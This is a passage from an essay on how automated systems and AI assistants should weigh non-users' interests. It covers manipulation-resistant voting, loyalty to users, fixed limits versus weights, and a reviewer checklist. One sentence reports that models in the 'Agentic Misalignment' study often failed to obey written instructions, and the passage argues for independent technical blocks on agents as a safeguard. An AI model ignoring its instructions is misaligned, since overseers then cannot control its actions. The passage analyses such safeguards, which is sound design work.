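Some methods are harder to manipulate. Suppose five residents report the longest wait they could accept at a crossing as 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 seconds. Both the average and the median (the middle answer) are 50. If the resident who wants 40 claims to want zero, the average falls to 42 but the median stays at 50. The median offers this protection only when people's wishes lie on a single scale. For other choices, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule does not use chance and at least three options can win, it either lets one voter decide every result or sometimes rewards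 a voter for lying.

Protecting minorities can make manipulation easier. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a group could have reduced every statement's score to zero by voting against them all. Measurements such as waiting times and sound levels rely less on what people say, but the company that owns the meters may also have an interest in the result.

### Loyalty to the user

People want a lawyer or doctor to be on their side, and many expect the same of an AI assistant. A tenant who asks for help with a letter about a broken boiler does not want the assistant to soften it for the landlord's sake. If a model gave everyone's interests equal weight, users could not trust it with private matters, and it would make political judgements nobody had authorised. The Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides" what "future society should choose".

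But professional loyalty has limits. A lawyer argues only for the client but may not lie to the court. Similarly, an assistant can write the tenant a forceful letter without inventing a gas leak. A rule against harming or deceiving others interferes with loyalty much less than giving positive weight to their welfare, because it does not require the assistant to work for the landlord. Alamdari and colleagues' no-harm version has a similar asymmetry, since it gives the software no reward for helping others.

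The argument from loyalty is much weaker for ambient AI. Shoppers do not confide in a supermarket's cameras, and the user is usually a company with far more power than the people its system affects. The shop can fairly expect its software to look for thieves, but it has no relationship of trust that would be damaged if the software also considered the harm a false alert does to a shopper.

### When a fixed rule is safer than a weight

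However much finite weight the objective gives to residents' interests, a large enough benefit to other people can outweigh them. Suppose the city counts every resident's minute ten times. With 1,000 drivers, the software chooses plan C. Above about 3,300 drivers it switches to plan B, and above 30,000 it switches to plan A, although each resident still loses 20 minutes. That may be acceptable for a short delay, but a fixed limit is safer for a harm that nobody should have to bear, such as lasting illness or a crossing signal that turns red while someone is still in the road.

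A fixed rule is also safer when estimates of harm are unreliable. If software compares 100 plans and underestimates the harm of a few, those few will look better than they are, so the software is more likely to choose one of them. More powerful software can make this worse by searching through more plans. A limit on measured noise still applies when the prediction was wrong, provided that something stops the system once the noise exceeds the limit.

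The safest limits work independently of the system they restrict. Other goals can outweigh even a large penalty in the objective, and a written instruction works only if the model obeys it, which the models in *Agentic Misalignment* often failed to do. American traffic signals, for example, have a separate device called a conflict monitor, which switches a junction to flashing lights if the controller gives conflicting streams of traffic a green light at once. A technical block on an agent's form submissions works the same way.

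Weights suit small, frequent and reversible effects, where some trade-off is unavoidable. A rule that no pedestrian may wait longer than 30 seconds would hold up an ambulance. Rules can also contradict one another or leave the software with no permitted option, for example when a burst water main closes a road. Every rule therefore needs a fallback, such as returning to a fixed timetable and alerting an engineer. Any exception should be narrow and logged.

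### Checking an objective

A reviewer does not need to read the code to find out whether non-users count.

1. Take the list of affected groups from the impact assessment and ask which term in the objective, or which fixed limit, covers each one. A group with neither has a weight of zero.
2. Ask who chose the weights and caps, and for their reasons. "The supplier's default" means that nobody responsible for the system has considered the question.
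3. Have the engineers halve and double each weight. If the system's choices hardly change, an argument about the exact number is unnecessary. If they change a lot, the people affected should help to set it.
4. Look at the person who does worst, as well as the average, and at whether it is the same person every day.
5. Compare predicted effects with measured ones after a month, using measurements that the deployer does not control.
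6. Count how often each cap has stopped the system from doing something. If it never has, the system may be harmless, or the cap may be too high to protect anyone.
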